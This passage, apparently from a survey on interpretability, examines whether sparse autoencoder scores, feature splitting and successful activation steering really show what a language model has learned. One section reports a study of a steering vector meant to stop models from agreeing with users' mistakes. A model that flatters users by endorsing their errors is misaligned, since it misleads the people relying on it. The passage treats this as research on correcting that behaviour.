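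Many newer SAEs limit the number of active latents directly. A TopK SAE keeps the k strongest latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some activations can use more latents than others.

This objective doesn't take into account what the network does with its activations, and the vectors needn't come from a network. A low loss doesn't guarantee an informative dictionary either. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely large SAE could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with one latent at a time, by storing every activation as its own entry.

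### How a language model scores a latent

SAEs often have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to examine by hand. Researchers therefore give a language model passages on which a latent fires strongly, with the relevant tokens marked, and ask it to describe what the latent responds to. A language model then uses the description to predict which new passages make the latent fire. The latent's score measures how often these predictions are right.

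The score's baseline depends on the mix of passages. In *SAEBench*, each latent's test has ten random passages and four on which the latent fires. If the latent doesn't fire on any of the random ones, a model that always answered "doesn't fire" would be right 71% of the time. Other researchers use equal numbers of each, so that guessing gives 50%.

Heap and colleagues, who trained SAEs on random transformers, mostly used a variant called fuzzing. Fuzzing marks certain tokens in each passage, and the language model judges whether the latent fires on them. The paper reports the result as an AUC.

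In each variant, a high score means a short description predicts when the latent fires. A latent that fires only on the word "papers" is therefore about as easy a case as possible.

### Similar scores from random weights

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions and a control that received noise as input.

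| Version | Weights in the layers | Vector that enters for a given word |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained, the same every time |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random, with the trained weights' mean and variance | Trained, the same every time |
| Re-randomised, embeddings included | Random, with the trained weights' mean and variance | Random, the same every time |
| Step 0 | The model's own weights before training | Random, the same every time |
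| Noise control | Trained | New random noise every time |

They trained each SAE on 100 million tokens of text and scored 100 randomly chosen latents from each, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write and test descriptions of the latents. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and all three random versions largely overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of trained and random networks about equally well. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones.

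The control fails even though its weights are trained, and the random versions succeed with untrained weights. The score therefore depends more on a word always entering as the same vector than on whether the network has learned anything. This is the same kind of artifact as the sentiment probe's result on random BERT.

Individual latents support this reading. In one re-randomised network, a latent at layer 20 fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described it as responding to nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something. The latent was just detecting a string of letters, but someone who saw only the description might think the network had a concept of authority.

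The score can also fail to distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B with a dictionary only twice as large as the activation and only four active latents. These SAEs reconstructed the activations much less well than the usual ones, but their latents scored about the same. The score does reflect some differences, though, since an SAE trained on only one million tokens scored much lower in later layers.

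### Do random networks preserve sparse structure or create it?

Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations, one of which is that text already has a sparse structure that random layers preserve. Each position holds one token out of about 50,000, so almost every possible token is absent.

Matrix multiplication can't easily destroy this structure. Suppose "cat" enters as (1, 0), "dog" as (0, 1) and "sun" as (−1, −1), and a layer turns (a, b) into (2a + b, b). The three words become (2, 0), (1, 1) and (−3, −1). An SAE can put these vectors in its dictionary and still use one latent per word. More generally, if an activation is Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z is a sparse list of their strengths, multiplying it by W gives (WD)z, which has new directions but the same z.

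The other explanation is that random layers amplify sparse structure, or even create it. To test this, Heap and colleagues made artificial data with 512 features in 256 dimensions, about five of them active at a time. SAEs could represent these data much more sparsely than they could random noise with the same mean and spread. But most of the difference disappeared after both had passed through a small random network. This suggests that the outputs of random networks look fairly sparse whatever the input. SAEs also did better on both real word vectors and noise after a random network had processed them.

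Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more. Their noise control suggests that amplification alone can't account for the description scores. Even if a network turns noise into something sparse, the resulting latents have no stable relation to the words, so no description of the text could predict when they fire. Amplification may matter more for reconstruction, which doesn't require a connection to the text.

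Heap and colleagues note that in earlier research on chess transformers, SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure when the weights were trained than when they were random. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, does not correspond to a single rare token in the input, so the network must do more than preserve the input's structure for an SAE to find it.

### Which latents respond to more than one word?

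If latents from random networks mostly respond to single words, a measure of how many different words a latent responds to should distinguish random networks from trained ones. Heap and colleagues took the passages on which a latent fired most strongly, calculated the share of its total activation that fell on each token, and computed the entropy of those shares. A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of zero. One that divides its activation equally among four tokens has an entropy of 2 bits, and an equal split among more tokens gives a higher value.

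Average entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represented more abstract things. It was generally lower in the random models and did not rise in the same way. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* found a compatible pattern among 3.5 million latents from five models, with single-token latents concentrated in layer 0.

High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is abstract, because a latent that fires on an arbitrary mixture of words also has high entropy. The noise control had consistently high entropy too. The trained Pythia-6.9B stood out because some of its latents had both high entropy and a high description score, meaning that they fired on many different tokens but a short description still predicted when they fired. In the random versions, latents that fired on more tokens tended to have worse scores.

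An average over all latents can hide this difference or even reverse it. Suppose single-word latents score 0.9 and more abstract ones score 0.8 because they are harder to describe. A random network with only single-word latents would average 0.9. A trained network with some abstract latents would score lower because it had learned more. If 40% of its latents were abstract, it would average 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86.

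### Comparisons that do find a difference

Heap and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research on one-layer transformers found clearly higher description scores for trained weights than for random ones. The forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* quotes what that research reported about the random network. Many of its latents fired on single tokens, such as "span" or "file". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of computer code or LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the researchers could make little sense of them. One participant in the discussion also pointed to a latent that tracks position in the text, and argued that an SAE trained on a random transformer wouldn't contain one.

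Others in the discussion blamed the evaluation methods for the similar scores. *SAEBench* provides some evidence for this, because it includes tests with labelled concepts. Karvonen and colleagues trained one set of SAEs on layer 10 of the trained Pythia-1B and another on the same layer with the model's weights from before training. The trained model's SAEs had only slightly higher description scores but did much better on two other tests.

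One was sparse probing, which finds the few latents that best distinguish examples of a concept from other examples and trains a linear probe only on those. The other was spurious correlation removal, which starts with a classifier that relies partly on gender because it was trained on biographies of male professors and female nurses. The researchers set the latents most related to gender to zero and measure how much better the classifier then distinguishes professors from nurses when both groups include men and women.

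Some of the gap in sparse probing comes from the networks rather than the SAEs. Probes on the full activations were 94% accurate for the trained network and 84% for the random one, so there was less for an SAE to find in the random network. Comparing SAEs with direct readings of the activations within each network avoids this problem. On the random network, the SAEs did about as well as the direct readings, or worse, so they added little.

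The random network's SAEs scored higher on a third test, targeted probe perturbation. In this test, researchers train a probe for each of several classes, set the latents most relevant to one class to zero, and check whether only that class's probe loses accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the reversal, because the random network's probes were less accurate to begin with. Single-word latents might also raise scores on this test. If a probe recognises dentists mainly by the word "dental", removing the latent for that word would make this probe less accurate without affecting the one for architects.

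### Freezing part of the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE instead. They used three baselines:

- Frozen Decoder: the dictionary vectors are random and never change, so the SAE learns only when each latent fires.
- Soft-Frozen Decoder: the dictionary vectors start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
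- Frozen Encoder: the directions along which the latents read activations are random and never change. The SAE learns the thresholds and the dictionary vectors.

The baselines scored 0.87 on automated descriptions, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, according to the paper's summary. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 on sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on causal editing. Causal editing tests whether swapping some latents between "Paris" and "Tokyo" makes the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as its language. The score averages success at changing the chosen attribute and success at leaving the others unchanged.

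These figures come from different baselines, and no single baseline matches full training on every measure. The table shows the main results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 160 active latents. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reproduces.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
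|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The Frozen Decoder does best among the baselines on probing, but its encoder is trained, and probing depends only on when latents fire, which the encoder determines. Automated description doesn't use the decoder either. Good scores on these tests therefore can't show that an SAE's dictionary vectors match anything in the model. The random vectors also contain some information about the model, because Korznikov and colleagues drew them to vary in the same directions as real activations. With vectors drawn uniformly from all directions, the probing score was 0.67.

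The Frozen Encoder is the more demanding comparison for tests of when latents fire, and the gap is wider on these tests. On probing with one latent, where guessing scores 0.5, full training beats chance by 0.22 and the Frozen Encoder beats it by 0.14. Only about 30% of the Frozen Encoder's latents had description scores above 0.7, while the average for full training was 0.90.

Even so, 0.14 is high for random directions. This is partly because the test picks the best of 73,728 latents, but that can't explain all of it. If directions were uniformly random in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 to any given direction would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09 with it. Real activations vary much more in some directions than others, so a concept can show up along many directions at once, as truth did for Roger's untrained probes.

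### How random is a soft-frozen dictionary?

The Soft-Frozen Decoder comes closest to full training on descriptions and causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature direction has a less than 10⁻³¹⁵ chance of having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting vector. They conclude that the SAE must be combining nearly fixed random directions efficiently, without learning meaningful ones.

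But a vector can change considerably and still have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction. If its length is one, it can consist of 0.8 times that direction plus 0.6 times any perpendicular direction. Training can therefore raise a random vector's cosine with a given feature from about 0.02 to about 0.6. The dictionary vectors can't closely copy the model's features, but a large part of each can be learned.

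Tightening the limit gives some support to both views. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, the causal editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, but the learned part can still have a length of 0.31 under that limit. With the dictionary frozen, the score was about 0.55. So causal editing doesn't require accurate dictionary vectors, but a small amount of learning seems to account for much of the performance.

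A causal editing score of 0.55 is also only slightly better than making no change. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, with full marks for leaving other attributes alone and none for changing the chosen one. On layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, one Frozen Decoder SAE failed completely, with zero explained variance and probing at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE of the same type. Since a broken SAE can score that close to a working one, we can learn little about either trained or frozen SAEs from a near tie between them.

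### Small gaps and significant gaps

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with three random seeds and tested whether fully trained SAEs did better than each frozen version. Across two types of SAE and three layers from two models, the advantage of full training was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Three seeds give a test little power, so the comparisons without a significant difference don't show that the SAEs were equally good. In Gemma, the gaps in one-latent probing were wider on layer 19 than on layer 12. On layer 19, a fully trained JumpReLU SAE scored 0.81 and its best frozen version scored 0.74.

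A statistically significant gap between a trained SAE and the frozen baselines is evidence that training the SAE adds something the test can detect. But if the gap is small, a researcher who knows only that an SAE scored 0.70 can't tell whether its dictionary was trained. Korznikov and colleagues therefore recommend training the frozen baselines alongside any new SAE and reporting the gap on each test, with several seeds where possible.

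Some tests distinguish trained SAEs from random baselines more clearly. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared SAEs trained on the image model CLIP with an untrained SAE and with random activations. Of the metrics tested, only TAPAScore and the paper's own scores for matching latents to concepts clearly distinguished the trained SAEs from both. Several metrics common in earlier work did not.

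### What the scores can certify

Good reconstruction shows that a set of activations has a structure the SAE can represent with few latents. A good description score shows that some pattern in the text predicts when a latent fires. Neither shows that the network learned the pattern, because a random network can produce the same results.

These results don't show that SAEs find nothing, because a score that is about the same with or without learned features isn't evidence either way. Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that SAEs capture only what random transformers also contain. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a criticism of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". In their tests on artificial data, SAEs did miss most of the planted features, but that finding is separate from the near ties on real models.

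The evidence that an individual latent reflects something the network learned can also be much stronger than the average score suggests. A latent that fires on the word "papers" can be explained without assuming the network learned anything. It is much harder to attribute a latent to the input alone if it fires on many different words with a common meaning and has no counterpart in SAEs trained on versions of the same network with random weights.

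Even then, the network may not use what the latent detects. One participant in the forum discussion was unsurprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model. This is possible because SAEs are trained to represent whatever the activations contain, including information that later layers ignore. Of the scores in the table, only causal editing depends on how the model responds when the SAE's latents change.

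## Does feature splitting show that a concept has parts?

The latents that an SAE learns depend on how many the researcher allows. In a larger SAE trained on the same activations, several narrower latents often replace a single broad one. For example, latents for algebra and geometry might replace one for mathematics. Researchers call this feature splitting. The training objective can produce such splits even when the data contain no corresponding parts, so splitting alone doesn't show that a concept has parts.

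### From one latent to many

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues introduced the term "feature splitting" in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2023), which studied a one-layer transformer. In an SAE with 512 latents, one latent responded to base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. An SAE with 4,096 latents had three base64 latents. One fired mainly on letters, one mainly on digits, and one on base64 strings that encode readable text. An SAE with 16,384 latents had many more.

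Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of features, which an SAE of unlimited size would find. If so, a small SAE would summarise the model's features, and each split in a larger SAE would reveal a distinction the model already makes.

### A third latent for two features

Suppose a network has two features, A and B, that turn on and off independently, each on half the time. When a feature is on, it adds a vector of length 1 to the activation, and the two features' vectors are perpendicular. The activation is therefore (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1), each a quarter of the time.

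An SAE with one latent per feature can rebuild all four exactly. Its mean L0, the average number of active latents, is (0 + 1 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1. Every active latent has a strength of 1, so the mean L1, the average total strength, is also 1.

If we add a third latent with the vector (1, 1)/√2, which also has length 1, it can reconstruct (1, 1) with a strength of √2 ≈ 1.41 while the other two latents stay off. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the mean L0 falls to 0.75 and the mean L1 to (0 + 1 + 1 + 1.41)/4 ≈ 0.85. For an activation (a, b), a standard encoder can compute the three strengths as ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a) and √2 × ReLU(a + b − 1).

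Someone comparing the two SAEs would see the latent for A split into "A without B" and "A with B", although the data contain no third feature. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) point out in *Interpretability as Compression* that such a split always lowers L0 by exactly the probability that both features are on.

### A thousand random latents

The preference for more latents can be much stronger than this. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, generated points from two clusters in 100 dimensions. The cluster centres were 4 apart, and each coordinate had noise with standard deviation 1. One might expect the best dictionary to have two latents, one pointing to each centre.

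They compared the best dictionary of that kind with 1,000 vectors drawn at random from the same distribution as the data. The random dictionary had a lower total loss at every L1 penalty weight up to about 7. Above that weight, the two-latent dictionary fired on fewer than 2% of the points. The random vectors didn't depend on any training sample, so more data wouldn't reverse the result.

The noise probably explains it. The variance along the line between the centres is 5, of which 4 comes from the clusters. The other 99 directions contain only noise, with a total variance of 99. Two latents on that line can't reconstruct any of this noise, but 1,000 vectors can reconstruct some of it. The training objective doesn't distinguish noise from features, so a larger SAE can lower its loss by fitting either.

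Makelov and colleagues also found splitting in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Whether the repeated name came first or second is a property with only two values, but in one attention head the SAEs divided it among ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small group of sentences with no clear meaning in common, and the groups mostly didn't overlap.

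The SAEs were retrained with different random seeds and with different data to check for overfitting. The new position latents resembled the earlier ones more than chance would predict, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation. But this doesn't show that the model divides position into ten parts, because all the SAEs had the same objective and were trained on the same model.

A dictionary built from labels suggests that fewer parts are enough. It had one vector for each position, and swapping one vector for the other changed the model's answer as intended more than 80% of the time. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), found no study showing that the ten or more latents have distinct causal roles.

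### When a general latent goes silent

The "both on" example needed an extra latent, but when one feature occurs only alongside another, an SAE can lower its penalty without adding a latent. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call the result feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). Their example is a model with one feature for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". The second feature never occurs without the first, because "short" starts with S.

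An SAE could have one latent for "starts with S" and another for "short", with both firing on the word "short". Alternatively, the "short" latent's vector could include the "starts with S" direction, so that it reconstructs the activation by itself. The "starts with S" latent would then fire on every S-word except "short". The reconstruction is equally good, but "short" needs only one active latent instead of two.

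Chanin and colleagues tested this on artificial data with four features and four latents. The SAE recovered all four features when they were independent, but learned the absorbed solution when one feature could occur only with another.

They found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. One latent in layer 3 seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, which combines how often it is right when it fires with how many of the S-words it fires on. But it did not fire on "short", and a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent's vector had a component along the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as large as the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

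They then asked the model for the word's first letter. Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly reduced the score of the correct letter relative to the others. When they first removed the "starts with S" direction from the latent's vector, setting the latent to zero no longer had much effect. The model was therefore using the information that "short" starts with S, even though the SAE's "starts with S" latent was off.

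Chanin and colleagues measured how common this is, starting with the words whose first letter a linear probe identified correctly. They counted a case of absorption when all the latents for that letter were inactive and a single other latent carried the information. According to Shi and colleagues, average rates reached about 0.35 and were higher in wider and sparser SAEs. The measure relies on hand-chosen thresholds and covers only first letters. It also misses cases where several latents share the absorbed information, so Chanin and colleagues think it probably underestimates absorption.

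### What an optimal dictionary can contain

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that splitting and absorption both follow from the objective. In an optimal dictionary, if one latent fires only when another does, their vectors must point the same way.

In the "short" example, the separate latents fire with a total strength of 1 + 1 = 2. If the "short" latent takes over a tenth of the "starts with S" direction, the "starts with S" latent can fire at 0.9, while the "short" latent must fire at √(1² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.005. The total falls to 1.905, and accuracy is unchanged. Even a small step towards absorption therefore lowers the loss, so training won't settle on the separate latents.

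More generally, Dorrell compares the angle between two latents' vectors with the values that one latent takes while the other is off. "Labrador" is always off when "dog" is off, so it takes only one value there, and the pair is unstable at any nonzero angle. An SAE can avoid this instability by replacing "dog" with a latent for each breed, which is splitting. It can also keep one latent for dogs of all other breeds, which is absorption. We should therefore expect both even if the network represents "dog" and "labrador" as separate features.

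Independent features such as A and B are stable in a dictionary with two latents, because each takes its full range of values whether or not the other is on. But adding latents can lower the loss. Dorrell shows that in a wide enough dictionary, one optimal solution gives every data point its own latent. For A and B, an SAE that can also shift its starting point to (0.5, 0.5) could reduce the mean L1 from 0.85 to 0.71 by using four latents, one for each combination, including "neither on".

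This is a problem for the conjecture that an SAE of unlimited size would find an ideal set of features, since such an SAE might just list the data. However, the theory assumes an ideal encoder and an L1 penalty. Standard encoders are more limited, and TopK and BatchTopK SAEs don't use an L1 penalty.

Dorrell also tested the theory on an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Among about 3,700 active latents, no pair violated the condition on the kind of web text used for training, but some pairs did on code and on French and German Wikipedia. For example, a latent for French loan words fired so widely on French text that it was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was. So the absence of nested latents on ordinary text reflects how the SAE fits its training data, and doesn't show that the model lacks hierarchies.

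### Evidence that a split is real

Some splits seem to reflect distinctions in the model. After a single digit in base64, another digit is unlikely to be the next token, because the tokenizer would have merged the two. Bricken and colleagues found that the latent for base64 digits raised the scores of digit tokens much less than the latent for letters did. A latent for "the" in mathematical writing raised the scores of words such as "denominator", while a narrower one for machine learning raised those of "dataset" and "classifier". SAE training doesn't use the model's predictions, so these effects are evidence about the model.

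Distinctive effects on token scores don't prove that each narrow latent is a separate feature. In this one-layer model, a latent's direct effect on token scores is a linear function of its vector, so the "both on" latent would also have a distinctive effect, equal to the effect of A plus the effect of B. A better test is whether a narrow latent does something that the sum of the broader features can't.

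Bricken and colleagues give a reason to expect that a model would sometimes have a dedicated feature for "the" in physics text. If it represents "the" and physics separately, it can only add the scores of words that follow "the" to those of words common in physics. A dedicated feature could make more precise predictions. They thought this was probably part of why features split, but acknowledged that the L1 penalty might also be making their SAEs learn overly specific latents.

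It is also possible that the smaller SAE was wrong. An SAE with too few latents can reduce its error by merging correlated features, which Shi and colleagues call hedging. If a larger SAE separates those features, the split corrects that mistake.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) tested which latents in a larger SAE contain new information by inserting them into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, while others could only replace latents that the smaller SAE already had. The "both on" latent would fail this test because two latents already rebuild the data perfectly. According to Shi and colleagues, adding all the new latents lowered the smaller SAE's squared error by about 10%, so some of what larger SAEs find is new.

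Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the first one's 49,152 dictionary vectors. It had 2,304 latents and explained about 55% of the variance in those vectors, using about four latents for each. This suggests that many latents in large SAEs are combinations of simpler ones, but the second SAE also had a sparsity objective, so its components aren't necessarily the model's own features.

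### Counting bits instead of latents

Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest choosing the SAE that gives the shortest description of the activations, measured in bits. If a latent is either on or off, and is on with probability p, reporting its state takes an average of −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. This average is highest when p is 0.5 and low for a latent that is rarely on. The table applies the formula to the examples above, assuming the code treats each latent separately. For absorption, it uses the frequencies in Chanin and colleagues' artificial data, where the general feature is on 25% of the time and the specific one 5%.

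| Data | Latents | Mean L0 | Mean L1 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B independent | One per feature | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| A and B independent | Extra latent for "both on" | 0.75 | 0.85 | 2.43 |
| A and B both on 45% of the time | One per feature | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| A and B both on 45% of the time | Extra latent for "both on" | 0.55 | 0.74 | 1.57 |
| Specific feature only with general one | One per feature | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
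| Specific feature only with general one | Absorbed | 0.25 | 0.27 | 1.01 |

The extra latent lowers L0 and L1 in both cases, but it lowers the bit count only when A and B usually occur together. Description length therefore rules out some unhelpful splits, but it doesn't show whether the network has a separate feature for the combination.

It doesn't prevent absorption either, at least if the code encodes each latent separately. A better code would record the specific feature only when the general one is on. The unabsorbed latents would then need 0.99 bits, slightly fewer than the absorbed ones. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore propose SAEs with latents arranged in trees.

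They also trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and compared those with equal reconstruction error. The widest and sparsest SAE had latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset, and the narrowest had latents that looked like small fragments of digits. The SAE with the shortest description length had latents resembling pen strokes, which several digits can share. Minimising L0 alone would have favoured the SAE with whole-digit latents.

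### Nested dictionaries

A more direct remedy is to change the training objective. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs in which smaller dictionaries are nested inside larger ones. In their largest experiment, the first 2,048 latents were trained to reconstruct each activation by themselves, as were the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors at every size.

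This penalizes absorption. Suppose "starts with S" is among the first latents and "short" is not. On the word "short", the small dictionary misses only the "short" direction if the general latent fires, for a squared error of 1, but it misses both directions if the general latent doesn't fire, which raises the error to 2.

Bussmann and colleagues compared nested SAEs with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active latents.

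| Measure | BatchTopK | Nested |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Both SAEs were trained on activations from the same layer of the same model, so most of the absorption in the ordinary SAE must come from its objective, as must the split of each letter into three latents. The two kinds of SAE had similar automated description scores, which suggests that those scores barely reflect absorption. A description such as "words starting with S" can predict most of a latent's behaviour even if the latent doesn't activate on some S-words.

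The nested SAEs took about 50% longer to train. They are also designed to put broad latents first, so finding a hierarchy in one doesn't show that the model uses that hierarchy, as Shi and colleagues note. For first letters, separate evidence comes from the ablation on "short", which showed that Gemma uses the general "starts with S" direction even on a word that has its own latent.

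## Does successful steering show that the model uses a direction?

Chanin and colleagues learned what Gemma uses by removing a direction, but researchers more often add one and watch how the model's behavior changes. A vector can steer a model well even if most of the vector is unrelated to what the model uses, and the usual way of building steering vectors makes this likely. So if adding a "truth" vector makes a model more truthful, that doesn't show that the model represents truth along that vector.

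That method is contrastive activation addition (CAA). Its steering vector is the difference in means, computed from pairs of texts where one text shows the behaviour and the other doesn't.

### Why the difference in means moves so many readouts

Suppose the model's later layers compute a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Because averages are linear, adding the difference in means to the activation raises this sum by exactly the gap between its averages on the two classes. In the film-review example, the difference in means is (3, 4). If the later layers read only the first entry, the sum averages 4 on positive reviews and 1 on negative ones, and adding the vector raises it by 3.

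The research group EleutherAI proved that this gap is positive for every linear readout that predicts the label better than a constant guess. Equivalently, the readout's weights have a positive inner product with the difference in means. The theorem holds for any convex loss that never increases when the score moves towards the correct class.

For the proof, suppose a readout's average score is no higher on positive examples than on negative ones. As in the proof about erasure, replacing each example's score with its class average can't increase a convex loss. Replacing both class averages with the overall average can't increase it either, because this can only raise the positive class's score and lower the negative class's. Every example now has the same score, so the original readout was no better than a constant guess. Any readout that does better must therefore have a positive gap.

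Only the difference in means is guaranteed to raise every linear readout that averages higher on the target class. Suppose the difference in means is (2, 0) and the model reads the activation with weights (1, −10). The readout averages 2 higher on the target class, and a step of length 1 along (1, 0) raises it by 1. But a step of the same length along (0.8, 0.6), only 37° away, changes it by 0.8 − 6 = −5.2. EleutherAI showed that the difference in means has the best worst case when the researcher doesn't know which readout the model uses.

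The difference in means is therefore a sensible choice for changing behaviour but a poor one for identifying a concept. Suppose one coordinate tracks whether a claim is true, averaging 1 on true claims and −1 on false ones. Another tracks whether the claim is popular, averaging 0.5 on true claims and −0.5 on false ones. The difference in means is (2, 1). If what the model affirms depends only on the popularity coordinate, adding this vector still raises that coordinate by 1, and a researcher could easily mistake the result for an effect of the truth coordinate.

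The theorem doesn't guarantee that behaviour will change, since the model may not use any such readout. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found a signal in Gemma for whether a gain or loss had been realised. A linear readout of this signal worked on new prompts, but steering along it didn't reliably change the model's risky choices. Successful steering is therefore some evidence that the model responds to something correlated with the label.

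### Steering the wrong concept

*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested a vector meant to stop models from agreeing with users' mistakes. For each of 64 facts, it used one prompt in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right, and it scored two models in two ways. Steering improved all four scores when the user was wrong, but lowered three of the four when the user was right. The vector may therefore have represented a correlated concept, disagreement, and made the models contradict users whether or not they were right. A test with only wrong users would have missed this, because contradicting a wrong user looks the same as being accurate.

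The result also depended on the method of measurement. When people rated free-form answers, the vector made DeepSeek-V2-Lite state the correct fact to users who were wrong 17 percentage points more often, without noticeably worsening its answers to users who were right. In Qwen3-14B, the vector had almost no effect on answers to either group.

A steering vector may also promote a particular word rather than a concept. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered models with function vectors, which researchers extract from examples of a task. When the experiment changed which label stood for which answer, the unsteered models followed the new rule. The steering effect didn't reverse to match, and part of it stayed tied to the original label.

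### How close does the vector have to be?

Suppose the model reads an activation along one direction, and a steering vector has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with that direction. The two are about 73° apart, and 91% of the vector's squared length is perpendicular to the direction the model reads. Adding the steering vector, scaled to length 10, still shifts the value the model reads by 3.

A random direction has a much smaller effect. In 4,096 dimensions, its cosine with the readout is typically about 1/√4,096 ≈ 0.016, so a step of length 10 shifts the readout by about 0.16, up or down. The first vector has 19 times that effect, even though it matches the readout poorly. So having a larger effect than a random direction shows that a vector is relevant to the behaviour, but not that it is the direction the model reads.

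Luo and colleagues measured this in Qwen3-14B, using 960 directions. They adjusted the strength of each direction so that all of them disrupted unrelated text equally, as measured by KL divergence (here, the average change in the model's next-token probabilities). The table groups the directions by their cosine similarity with the CAA vector.

| Average cosine with the CAA vector | Share of the CAA vector's effect |
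|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |
| 1.00 | 100% |

Directions at a cosine of 0.3 produced nearly three-quarters of the full effect, so the size of an effect is weak evidence of whether a researcher has found the right direction. The exact percentages may not apply in other settings, because the groups mix different kinds of direction and the experiment covered only one behaviour at one layer.

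Purely random directions averaged 26.5% of the effect. If the model responded linearly, they would average about zero, because a random direction is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. The 26.5% therefore probably comes from disturbing the model, whatever the direction. But disturbance can't explain all of the CAA vector's effect on this score, because reversing the vector changed the effect from 4.2 to −3.9.

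Comparing a steering vector with other meaningful directions is a stricter test than comparing it with random ones. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* compared vectors of equal length. In a Llama model, the intended task's vector had a normalised effect of 0.82, while four comparison directions had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In a Qwen model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.54 and a random one 0.18, but three other structured directions had effects between 0.61 and 0.67. A random control alone would have made the Qwen vector look specific to its task.

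### Vectors that the model can't tell apart

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues more generally that a model's output can't determine a unique steering vector. If the output doesn't respond to some direction, a researcher can add any amount of that direction to a steering vector without changing the result. For example, if the output depends on only the first of two coordinates, adding (10, 0) and adding (10, 50) have the same effect. The argument treats the model as approximately linear and requires a direction that doesn't affect the output on any prompt.

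Their experiments are weaker evidence that such directions are common. They estimated from only 200 prompts that most of the activation space is inert. Two hundred activations can't vary in more than 199 directions, so most of a 4,096-dimensional space would appear unused in any model.

Another test measured how far the model's next-token scores moved when a perpendicular vector of equal length was added to the steering vector, and how far they moved when the steering vector was replaced with a random one. Adding the perpendicular vector moved the scores only 0.47 to 0.73 times as far as the replacement did, which the paper took as support. But adding the perpendicular vector moves the activation by one vector length, while the replacement moves it by about √2 lengths, because the random vector is nearly at right angles to the steering vector. If the scores responded equally to every direction,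 the ratio would be 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. The five ratios in Qwen were close to this, between 0.67 and 0.73.

The perpendicular vector also moved Qwen's scores nearly as much as the steering vector did, so Qwen is sensitive to it. But adding it to the steering vector had little effect on the traits that Venkatesh and Kurapath were steering, such as formality. This fits the arithmetic for random directions and means that steering results can't distinguish the original vector from one 45° away.

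### Is steering more than a disturbance?

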